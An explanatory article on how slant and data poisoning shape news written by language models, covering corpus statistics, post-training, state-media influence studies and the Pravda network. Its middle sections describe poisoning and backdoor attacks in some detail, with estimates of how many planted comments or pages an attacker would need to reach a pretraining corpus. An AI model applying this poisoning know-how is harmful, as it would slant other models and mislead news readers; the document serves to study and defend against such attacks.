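# Bias and Data Poisoning in News Written by Language Models, and Why Careful Prompts Do Not Remove Them

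## How a language model comes to write a news article

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next piece of text, which also enables it to write. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, newspapers, websites and technology companies have used such models to draft, rewrite and summarise news. News produced this way is generated news, regardless of who publishes it.

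Generated news can favour one side of a story even if nobody at the publisher wanted it to. The bias may come from the ordinary make-up of the model's training text, or from text that somebody planted for developers to train on or for a search tool to fetch while the model writes. In a careful prompt, a journalist asks in good faith for accurate, neutral and properly sourced text. This remedy does less than one might expect, largely because much of what shapes the article happens before the journalist types anything.

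### Who uses models to write news

Newsrooms have built models into their publishing software. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists headline tools at Forbes, Reuters and the Associated Press, and describes other tools that summarize legislation and technical papers for reporters. Content sites, which depend on search traffic, use models more heavily. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the search-marketing firm Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and concluded that about half of all new articles since early 2025 were written mainly by models. That figure covers articles of every kind, including listicles, so it doesn't show what share of news models write.

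Readers also get generated news straight from their software. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet can summarise the news page a reader has open. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) audited all three. Chatbots answer questions about events. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a Reuters Institute survey in which 9% of respondents across six countries used AI for news, up from 3% in 2024. Many more people come across generated text without asking for it, and 57% had seen AI answers or summaries in the previous week, with search engines a main source. Propaganda networks use models too, and some, such as the pro-Russian Pravda network, publish pages that other people's models may later take in.

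*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how much published news is machine-written. The researchers collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers had put online between June and September 2025, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text. Pangram flagged 9.1% as AI-written in whole or in part. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was high for weather stories and much lower for stories about war and crime. Among articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, it was 31%. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found a disclosure of AI use in only 7.

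These findings depend on a detector, Pangram, and some of the researchers work for the company that sells it. An outside test found that Pangram had a false alarm rate of 0.08%, far too low to account for the result. A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with it on 88.2% of a test set of 1,000 articles. The "mixed" label is a weaker point. It covers nearly half of the flagged articles and doesn't show whether a reporter used AI to tidy a paragraph or to write it. The project's website, AI News Audit (2026), now includes articles up to 12 June 2026, but its overall share of about 9% still refers to the summer of 2025. The share may be lower elsewhere. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) classed between 96.4% and 98.7% of articles in three Turkish newspapers as human-written, but it used a different detector, which may explain some of the gap.

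### From corpus to draft

In an invented example, a reporter at a small newspaper in the town of Eastmere asks an AI assistant to turn their notes on a council vote about bus fares into an article.

Months or years before a language model writes an article, a developer trains it on a corpus, a collection of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calls the public web the largest source of such text. *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a small model with an openly published recipe. About 80% of its roughly 450 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) came from the web. Larger models need far more text. The Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) was trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens, which is roughly ten billion news stories at the average length of the articles in the American newspaper audit. Because nobody reads that much,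 developers use software to score documents for quality, remove duplicates and give some kinds of text extra weight. The OPEN-1B team kept only about a quarter of one web collection, based on an automatic score for educational value.

Some news reports enter the corpus many times because several outlets publish them. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) examined 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 in CC-News, a public news archive, and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. Most of these near-copies came from wire services, syndication and shared ownership. One agency's wording of an event can therefore look as if many reporters had chosen it independently. Software can catch plain copies, but when the researchers had language models reword 200 of the articles, their copy detector missed every one.

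The corpus also contains text written by older models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. Quality filtering does not seem to remove such text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) cites a count in which a detector labelled 31.1% of that month's web tokens as machine-written after filtering. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of pages and the second a share of tokens. The developer decides what goes into the corpus, within the limits of what site owners publish and crawlers can reach. The Eastmere reporter has no say in what it contains and usually cannot inspect it, because the developers of the leading models keep their corpora private.

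The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model works through the corpus and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the tokens xₜ in the corpus. This expression has no term for truth or fairness. If articles about fare rises in the corpus describe councils as "approving" them four times as often as "pushing them through", a well-trained model will give the two wordings probabilities in roughly that ratio in similar contexts. Even the developer, who runs this stage, cannot simply read off from billions of numbers how the model will describe a council vote.

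After pretraining alone, a model only continues documents. To get news articles from such "base" models, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, had to give them the opening of a document to extend: "The following is the 250-word full text of a news article". Assistants needed only an instruction to write one, because developers had trained them further on instructions, examples of good answers, and ratings that people or other models had given to their output. This stage, called post-training, also teaches the model the raters' preferences in tone and emphasis. Across nine models and 56,700 generated articles, Trhlik and Stenetorp found marked differences in political bias between base models and instruction-tuned ones, with a consistent bias in the latter. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about today's assistants, but they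 give reason to suspect that post-training can change a model's political slant as well as its manner. Developers may publish general principles for post-training, but for most commercial models journalists cannot see the individual examples and ratings.

The operator is the company that runs the product, and it comes between the developer and the reporter. It could be a software supplier, a browser maker or the newspaper's own parent group. The operator places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. This prompt might set the house style, rule out certain subjects or ask for an upbeat tone in local stories, and in most products the user never sees it. The browser summarisers are an extreme case, because the reader only presses a button and the operator has written all the instructions.

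The reporter's own prompt comes only then, with the notes from the meeting and a request for 400 words. A careful reporter would add instructions to stay neutral, attribute claims and invent nothing. The reporter can see and control every word of this prompt.

If the assistant has a search tool, it may also fetch web pages and add their text to the prompt, a step called retrieval. The operator or a search company decides how to rank the pages, and the site owners decide what is on them. The reporter may get a list of links but seldom learns what the tool passed over. There may be very little reliable reporting on bus fares in one small town. Researchers call this a data void, and whoever has published something on the subject dominates the results. The language of the question matters too. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) studied seven AI systems and found that, when users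 ask in a country's own language, the systems cite state-controlled outlets 1.65 times more than commercial outlets of the same size.

The system prompt, the reporter's notes and request, and the fetched pages reach the model as one long sequence of tokens. The model extends that sequence one token at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same request can produce a different article on a second run. The reporter can read the whole draft and change anything in it, but omissions are harder to notice, especially for an editor who was not at the meeting.

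### One vote, three correct sentences

Suppose that the facts in Eastmere are as follows. The council voted 7 to 4 on Tuesday to raise the bus fare from $2.00 to $2.30, the first rise in six years. The bus service had a deficit of $4 million. About 60 people protested outside the hall. The draft might open in any of these ways:

- **Plain version:** The council voted 7–4 on Tuesday to raise the bus fare from $2.00 to $2.30, the first increase in six years.
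- **Riders' version:** Bus riders will pay 15% more after the council pushed through a fare rise on Tuesday while protesters stood outside.
- **Deficit version:** The council acted on Tuesday to shore up a bus service with a $4 million deficit, adding 30 cents to a fare that had not moved in six years.

A fact checker would pass all three versions, but they differ in framing, which means which aspects of an event they stress and how they describe them. The riders' version presents the vote as a story about cost and protest, while the deficit version presents it as a story about a repair. Even the plain version frames the event, since it mentions neither the protest nor the deficit.

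Framing becomes slant when choices of wording, material, order or tone systematically favour one side or group. An article is slanted if its headline, quotations and verbs all favour the riders. The same term applies to a model that keeps producing the riders' version in articles about different towns, when the facts would support either version.

Manipulative output is text that pushes readers towards a view by means they are unlikely to notice, whether or not anyone intended it. An alert reader may notice the slant in "pushed through", but hardly any reader will notice that the article never mentions a deficit. An article that kept to the riders' version throughout would therefore meet the definition, even if the model produced it from statistical patterns alone. The definition is broad because it judges text by its likely effect on readers, which is the same whether or not anyone meant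 to manipulate them.

Suppose a group hostile to the council puts thousands of pages online that describe fare rises as the riders' version does, hoping next year's models will do the same. This is data poisoning, which means trying to change what a model writes by placing text where developers will train the model on it. The pages don't need to contain any false statements. Text that wasn't written for honest readers does get into training collections. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced one junk page into FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus. The page was generated by Nepenthes, a tool site owners use to trap crawlers in a maze of such pages, and was one of 53 from that maze that Common Crawl had captured. One page of junk getting past the filters is still far from a model being slanted.

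### Error, slant and planted slant

Arguments about AI in the news often conflate faults that have different causes and need different evidence. The simplest is factual error. If the draft wrongly gives the vote as 8–3, anyone with the minutes can correct it, and that one article is enough to prove the fault. Such errors are common. Russell and colleagues found hallucinations, meaning claims the model had made up, in 41% of the articles the detector labelled AI-generated.

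Slant without intent is harder to establish. Nobody at the developer, the operator or the newspaper chose the riders' version; the corpus or the ratings made it more probable. A single article is weak evidence, because a human reporter might have had good reasons to lead with the riders. The slant shows only when many articles are compared with a baseline, such as what human journalists wrote about the same events. A summary can also be fully accurate and still lean politically, so Xia and colleagues scored the browsers' summaries separately for accuracy and slant. They first marked each sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable against the source article, then placed the text on a five-point scale from far left to far right.

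Planted slant is deliberate. The finished sentence may be identical to one that is slanted by accident, so proving intent takes evidence from outside the article about who published the source text, when, and how it got into a corpus or a search result. Flooding the web with propaganda so that models absorb it in training or find it by retrieval is called LLM grooming, after "large language model". A more targeted method is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns in training but shows only when the input contains a certain trigger. A model with a backdoor might write evenly about every council except when the input names Eastmere's mayor, so tests on other towns would not reveal the problem.

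The reporter's prompt can supply the minutes, which should help with the vote count, and it can ask for neutrality. But the corpus, the ratings and the system prompt were in place before the reporter wrote it, and other people control the pages that the search tool fetches. The request for neutrality also works only through a model that the corpus and ratings have already shaped. The slant may well have entered through an input that the reporter cannot see.

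## How slant in ordinary training text reaches the model

The sum that pretraining minimises is called the training loss, and a small example shows why it makes a model copy the proportions of its corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 100 sentences about one fare rise, all identical up to the verb. In 70 of them the council "imposed" the rise, and in the other 30 it "approved" it. Let x be the probability that the model gives to "imposed" at that point, which leaves 1 − x for "approved". Summed over the 100 verbs, the loss is

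L(x) = −70 ln x − 30 ln(1 − x).

The slope of this curve is −70/x + 30/(1 − x). It is zero only where 70(1 − x) = 30x, which gives x = 0.7. The loss falls as x grows toward 0.7 and rises after that.

| Probability given to "imposed" | Loss over the 100 sentences |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 69.3 |
| 0.70 | 61.1 |
| 0.90 | 76.5 |
| 0.99 | 138.9 |

A model that gave the two verbs equal chances would have a higher loss than one that copied the corpus, so training moves the model away from balance and towards the 70 to 30 mix. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the same formula for any number of cases and any frequency, and applies it to synonyms. The synonym that is more common in the corpus should also be more common in the output. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves that the result holds for any number of possible next words. In each context, the best prediction gives each word a probability equal to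 the share of times it followed that context in the data. Even the best prediction leaves some loss, because the text itself varies. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) identifies this minimum loss as the conditional entropy, which in the example is 0.61 per verb.

The formula counts sentences regardless of who wrote them. If 60 of the 70 sentences with "imposed" are copies of one agency report, the best value of x is still 0.7 unless the developer removes the copies first.

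Real models only approximate this result. Most long passages occur once in a corpus, so the model has no ratio to copy and must generalise from similar passages. Even so, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that researchers often find base models well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign to claims match how often those claims are true. It adds that post-trained models may become less well calibrated.

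The way a product picks words from the model's probabilities can also turn a modest majority in the corpus into a near-uniform choice in the output. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 7 in 10 drafts will say "imposed". If it always takes the most likely word, all of them will. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) shows that no such fixed rule can reproduce a mixed distribution. A setting called temperature allows a middle course by sharpening the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares them and rescales, which turns 70% into 84%.

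### Slant in models with public training text

Testing whether real models follow their corpora in this way requires models with published training text. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, examined more than 780 versions of such models, saved at different points in training. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one loaded word, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and recorded which sentence each version gave a higher probability. They also counted how often the group and the loaded word appeared near each other in the corpus.

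At the start of training, the model's preferences had no relation to these counts, but a consistent positive correlation appeared by step 2,000 and persisted. In a model with one billion parameters, most of the stereotyping appeared in roughly the first 7% of pretraining, around when the model was learning to produce fluent language. Changing the corpus had mixed effects. For example, leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to balance on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests.

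Political opinion is harder to count than word pairs. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to label samples from the training data of three model families. Only about 5% of the documents in the pretraining corpora took a left- or right-leaning position, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements, in many wordings, and compared the answers with the positions in the data on eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88.

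That figure is high, but it rests on eight issues, and the researchers call it an association. The corpora also take such similar positions (their average correlation is 0.96) that a model would probably correlate well with a corpus it wasn't trained on. The result fits the loss argument, but it can't show that changing a particular corpus would change the model.

### State media in the corpus

Governments that control their media offer a better test, because their influence on the text is large and researchers can trace it. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for pages from state media, counting independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets. These pages made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but the share can be much larger in languages with little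 text online. It was 17.8% for Uyghur and 7.8% for Belarusian, and in both languages controlled outlets supplied more than half of the state-media pages.

Within English, the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last jump, from about 60% to 93%, to publishers blocking crawlers, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. They applied 2025 labels to every year, which exaggerates the rise somewhat. With 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

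For Chinese, the same method gives only 0.2%. But counting by outlet misses state text that other sites have copied. The most thorough investigation of the subject, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), starts from this problem and reports six linked studies, five of them about China.

The first study searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public corpus built from Common Crawl, for text from what the researchers call state-coordinated media. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users the thought of Xi Jinping. They counted a match when two documents shared many five-word sequences. Human coders judged that at least 85.6% of the pairs just above the cut-off for a match involved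 copying.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched the state text. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the name, while pages about football and the weather stayed near the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, which helps explain why a count by outlet is so much lower. Most of the matching documents shared only passages with the state text and were not full reprints. Waight and colleagues also report that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but that ratio compares copied passages with whole pages from one site. When they searched for text copied from Wikipedia in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

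Developers of commercial models might filter such text out, so the second study tested whether their models had been trained on it. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each, and checked whether the continuation nearly matched the original. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which was at least as high as their rate for phrases common on the rest of the Chinese web. Completing a phrase is good evidence that the wording was in a model's training data, though it could have come from a site that quoted the phrase to criticise it.

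These models were from 2023 and 2024. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, repeats the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and reports higher rates. Part of the increase may come from an extra instruction that told the newer models to continue the text without comment.

In the third study, the researchers changed the training text themselves. They continued pretraining versions of Llama 2 13b, an open model that had seen very little Chinese, each on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining Chinese web. They then gave every version the same English instruction training and asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from the original model given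 only the instruction training.

All three sets made the answers more favourable, and scripted news had the largest effect. The model trained on 6,400 scripted documents gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted documents, the model called China a democratic country, while the version trained on the same amount of ordinary web text still called it autocratic. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over to Japanese and, more weakly, Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

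If commercial models have learned from the same material, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which was which. The assistants rated the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. When a language model judged the answers, the gap was bigger for larger models than for smaller ones (88.2% for Claude Opus and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet).

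Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask, so the fifth study took real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from logs of ChatGPT use and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap remained. The logs are also relevant to generated news, because half of the political requests the researchers sampled asked ChatGPT to write something, usually for school or work.

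The sixth study went beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The researchers asked about 134 questions per country, in that language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to favour those in power more than the English answers did. In the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favourable as the English ones, or slightly less so. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' account in Good Authority, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

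### Does state control cause the difference?

The comparison between countries is a correlation, which differences in public opinion could also explain. People who write in Vietnamese or Turkmen may think better of their governments than people who write about those governments in English. A model that reproduced their views would show the same gap even if the governments had not influenced its training text. Press freedom also correlates with wealth and with how much text a language has online.

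When Waight and colleagues repeated the questions about the United States and China, the pattern did not appear, so the languages of less free countries do not simply produce more favorable answers about every country. Patriotism alone is also a poor explanation, because it should show up in countries with a free press too. The pattern could still arise because people in less free countries sincerely support their governments.

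The models in the pretraining experiment started out identical and received the same later training, so the difference between them must come from the added documents. Scripted news also had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on similar events, which suggests that the government's wording matters as well as the subject or the language. But the random web sample also raised favourability, so some of the gap between Chinese and English would probably exist without any scripted articles.

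Censorship also shapes that remainder, because it removes critical text before any crawler reaches it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a model for European languages, notes that laws against dissent leave mostly the state's view online in Russian on certain subjects. A model trained on this text will present that view as a consensus, when it dominates because the law restricts other views. Counting state articles can't measure this effect, because it comes from critical text that was never published.

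The experiment is much weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on the scripted articles at the end of its pretraining, and models tend to be influenced more by recent training data. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of tokens. The researchers also adjusted only a small set of added parameters to save computing power, and they started with a model whose training data included few other Chinese sources. They replicated the result with Llama 3.1, but say they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training. The 80% figure measures only how often an answer was more favourable, not how much more.

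Nobody has published the decisive experiment, which would be to train a full-sized commercial model twice, with and without the state text. The six existing studies are consistent with one another. The text is in a public corpus, commercial models can reproduce it, adding it to a small model shifts that model's answers, and commercial models show the shift that this would predict. State media control probably contributes to the gap, but how much of the gap it explains is unknown.

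None of this requires an attack on the model. The government wrote the scripted articles to persuade newspaper readers, and they appeared in Chinese newspapers between 2012 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments were targeting models, and they believe the influence on models has so far been unintentional. They compare the mechanism to data poisoning, but without the intent. Unlike the newspaper articles, the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl do raise the question of whether someone meant to influence models.

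### What post-training adds

A pretrained model's slant is only the starting point for the developer's later training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier habits. In the ideal case the result is

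new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β),

where r is the reward for a text and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the raters like calm wording, and the reward for "approved" is high enough to multiply its odds by seven. The corpus ratio of 70 to 30 in favour of "imposed" becomes 70 to 210, and the model now writes "approved" three times out of four. If the raters preferred the harsher verb by the same factor, "imposed" would rise to 94%. Post-training can therefore reverse a slant from the corpus or make it worse, depending on what the raters reward.

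Reward models can be politically biased. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three open reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. The researchers then trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones, using statements about science and everyday life with political content removed. The left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 cases.

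The researchers could not fully explain the lean to the left. Differences in style seemed to explain it on one of the four sets of facts but not on the others. The lean was strong on climate and labour unions, but on taxes the reward models preferred the right-leaning statements. GPT-3.5 wrote all of the political statements, so some of the effect may come from how it portrays each side. Reward models also only score text, so these results do not directly show a lean in what readers see.

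The examples used in post-training may be lopsided too. Ceron and colleagues found that left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in the example answers used to train OLMo 3, and by 4.5 to 1 in its preference data. Both ratios are well above those in the pretraining corpora, although only about 2.5% of the documents were political. The base model already leaned in the same direction on most issues, so in this case post-training seems to have strengthened the slant more than created it.

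Other leanings begin in post-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options through the training stages of a related model, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct. The bias stayed flat while the model trained on example answers, then jumped when the developers trained it on preferences between chat replies. A sister model that went through the same stages, but with preference data about the quality of reasoning, never acquired the bias. The content of the preference data evidently mattered more than the training method. Harmlessness isn't a party position, but *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the norms behind such aims correlate strongly with left-leaning ones, so training a model to be harmless will tend to make it lean left as well. The argument is conceptual,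 and it would take measurements to show how large the effect is.

But there is also good evidence that post-training can make a model's political writing more neutral. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 sentence openings. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and in another sentence called abortion access a right. The post-trained version described the health proposal neutrally and gave arguments on both sides of the abortion question. It was neutral or balanced on every political prompt. Tam suggests that many studies find a left-leaning bias because they make models agree or disagree with statements, which leaves no room for a balanced answer.

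That is a fair criticism of the agree-or-disagree tests, including the one Ceron and colleagues used, and news writing is closer to Tam's open-ended prompts. But Tam tested only one small model from 2024, and the prompts asked for arguments for and against, whereas a news writer has to choose verbs and decide what comes first. Trhlik and Stenetorp, who studied generated news articles, did find a consistent bias in instruction-tuned models.

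Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam had earlier located a direction in Llama's internal activity that separates the language of Republican politicians from that of Democrats. The direction was still there after post-training, but the model's positions along it covered less than a quarter of their former range, and it no longer drove what the model wrote. Yahia and colleagues found something similar for stereotypes when they swapped internal activity between the base and post-trained versions of three model families. Post-training appears to have taught Llama a habit of balance without removing the underlying partisan patterns. Tam warns that anything that gets around the habit, such as guessing a user's party and writing to suit it, can bring the partisan text back.

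## How planted text gets into a training corpus

The Chinese government's scripted articles reached public corpora even though nobody was targeting a model. An attacker who does target models has no more control over what happens to the text, because crawlers visit only some pages, software keeps only some of the words on each page, and filters then discard most of the pages. Earlier research on poisoning concentrated on a few well-known sources such as Wikipedia, but most training text comes from the ordinary web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text planted there would get through.

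### From a comment to a corpus

The researchers studied reader comments, because a comment puts an outsider's text on a page that somebody else owns. In Eastmere, the group hostile to the council wouldn't need a website of its own. It could write about fare rises under other people's articles and hope that a crawler copied the comments too. The group couldn't know which pages a developer would end up using, so each attempt would be a gamble. Graf and colleagues write the odds as a product of three probabilities:

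P(text enters the corpus) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

Each probability applies only to the cases that passed the step before it.

For the first, the researchers found signs of comment software on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl.

The second concerns extraction, in which a program strips menus, buttons and other clutter from a page and keeps what looks like the main text. The researchers worked on saved copies of pages to avoid interfering with real sites. They replaced existing comments with planted ones, each a question and answer of about 38 words. After extraction, 71.9% of the planted comments remained.

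Filtering removes far more. Rules about length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages with comments. Of those, 40.4% passed a check that the text was in English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a program that scores quality. Multiplied together, these rates give about 5.5%. The whole product is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13%, which is about one success in 740 attempts. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

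The planted comments made little difference to these odds. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and Graf and colleagues did not consider the gap significant. Having a language model reword the comments over several rounds did not significantly raise the pass rate either. The filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it.

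Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, the open corpus behind OLMo 3. The comparison is a little misleading because it sets a share of crawled pages against a share of documents in a corpus. Planted comments would also reach 0.13% of crawled pages only if somebody tried to plant one on every page in Common Crawl, and a single monthly release has about 2 billion pages.

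Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. At a rate of 0.00134 planted documents per page tried, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get that many into the corpus. Only about 6,300 of those pages would have any comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and think that automated commenting could reach that many.

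Their first probability is likely too high, because they counted every page with comments as open to an attacker. In a separate count, they found that fewer than a quarter of such pages let people post without an account. If only those pages count, the product falls to about 0.03%, which is below Wikipedia's share, and the number of attempts rises to about 820,000. An attacker could open accounts, but moderators and spam filters would delete some of the comments, and the researchers could not measure how many without posting on live sites. They also tested only the filters of Dolma 3, and commercial developers may use stricter or looser ones. The estimate is best read as an order of magnitude.

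Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini on pages that had passed every filter. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the pages and an artificial trigger word in 6.7%, but a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore protects fairly well against odd-looking triggers but much less well against plainly worded opinion, which is the kind of text most likely to slant a news article.

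The researchers found that text in advertisements doesn't get into the corpus, even though anybody can buy space on thousands of sites at once. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and did not find a single text advertisement. Most slots were empty, because an advertising network fills them only when a reader's browser runs a script, and Common Crawl saves pages without running scripts. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but in sealed frames that kept their text out of the page. None of the readable text in the slots came from an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles that a publisher runs in the style of its own reporting, and the result doesn't cover them because they are part of the page.

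### What planted comments did to small models

To test whether planted text affects a model, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with small amounts of planted comments. The comments favoured one of two rivals: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, the researchers held back 20 comparisons from training and used them to measure how often a model gave a higher probability to a text praising the favoured company than to the same text with the names swapped. Models trained without planted comments did so slightly more than half the time.

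The researchers then post-trained every model on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour, and tested it again. The table shows the results for the largest dose, where planted comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens. The shifts are in percentage points, measured against a clean model of the same size.

| Parameters in the model | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training | Share of the shift remaining |
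|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

Before post-training, the comments shifted models of every size by about the same amount. Afterwards, much less of the shift remained in the larger models. With so few comparisons, a remaining shift of one to three points is hard to distinguish from none.

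These comments imitated a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could easily detect. The researchers also tried versions in ordinary prose, which look more like something a reader would post. In the largest model, the prose versions were nearly as effective before post-training, with a shift of 18.2 points, but the shift disappeared afterward.

The amount of planted text mattered less than one might expect. With a hundredth as many planted tokens, the largest model still shifted by 11.2 points before post-training and 2.3 after it. That smaller dose, 0.001% of the model's roughly 52 billion training tokens, is still about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. At a success rate of one in 740, an attacker would need between 7 and 8 million attempts to plant that many. The figure of 250 documents comes from work on backdoors and is weak evidence of how much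 text it takes to change a general preference. Graf and colleagues tested no smaller dose, so the minimum is unknown.

The experiment is also only indirectly related to news, because it measured preferences between companies using the probabilities the models assigned to prepared sentences, and the models wrote no articles.

### The Pravda network

Propaganda networks provide evidence from the live web. They own their sites, so they can publish whatever they like and skip the first of the three steps.

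The best-known example is the Pravda network. Viginum, the French government's service against foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. According to Andreyeva, in *Taming the Machines*, a firm in Crimea called TigerWeb runs it. The most detailed description is *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation. It counts 97 sites, most aimed at a particular country or language and a few at targets such as NATO or Emmanuel Macron. The sites do no reporting of their own. Software copies articles from Russian state media such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them, and posts the same text on many sites.

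The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. Its researchers counted what ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours, then scaled the average up to all 97 sites and a full year. The estimate is rough because the Serbian site alone supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. It is also probably too low, because the sample left out the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days, more than the ten sampled sites together.

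The same report introduced the term "LLM grooming". The researchers inferred from the design of the network's sites that the intended readers were probably machines. The sites are awkward for people to use, with no search function, broken layouts and clumsy translations (the BRICS group of countries appears as "BRIKS"), but they are built to attract crawlers.

They offered two other explanations and said all three could be true at once. The network might be saturating the web so that people and other sites come across its stories. It might also be trying to make claims more believable by repeating them in many places. A site built to attract crawlers would serve those aims too, since search engines use crawlers. The researchers' argument from timing is even weaker. They date the network to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, but they say in a footnote that it was founded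 in early 2022.

Others have repeated the inference as fact. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that the network's content goes into the training data of major chatbots and treats the 3.6 million as the number of articles published in 2024. The American Sunlight Project wrote only of a "likelihood" when it announced its own findings. Audits in which chatbots repeat the network's claims don't prove that its articles were in the training data, because a chatbot with a search tool can fetch a page that its model never trained on.

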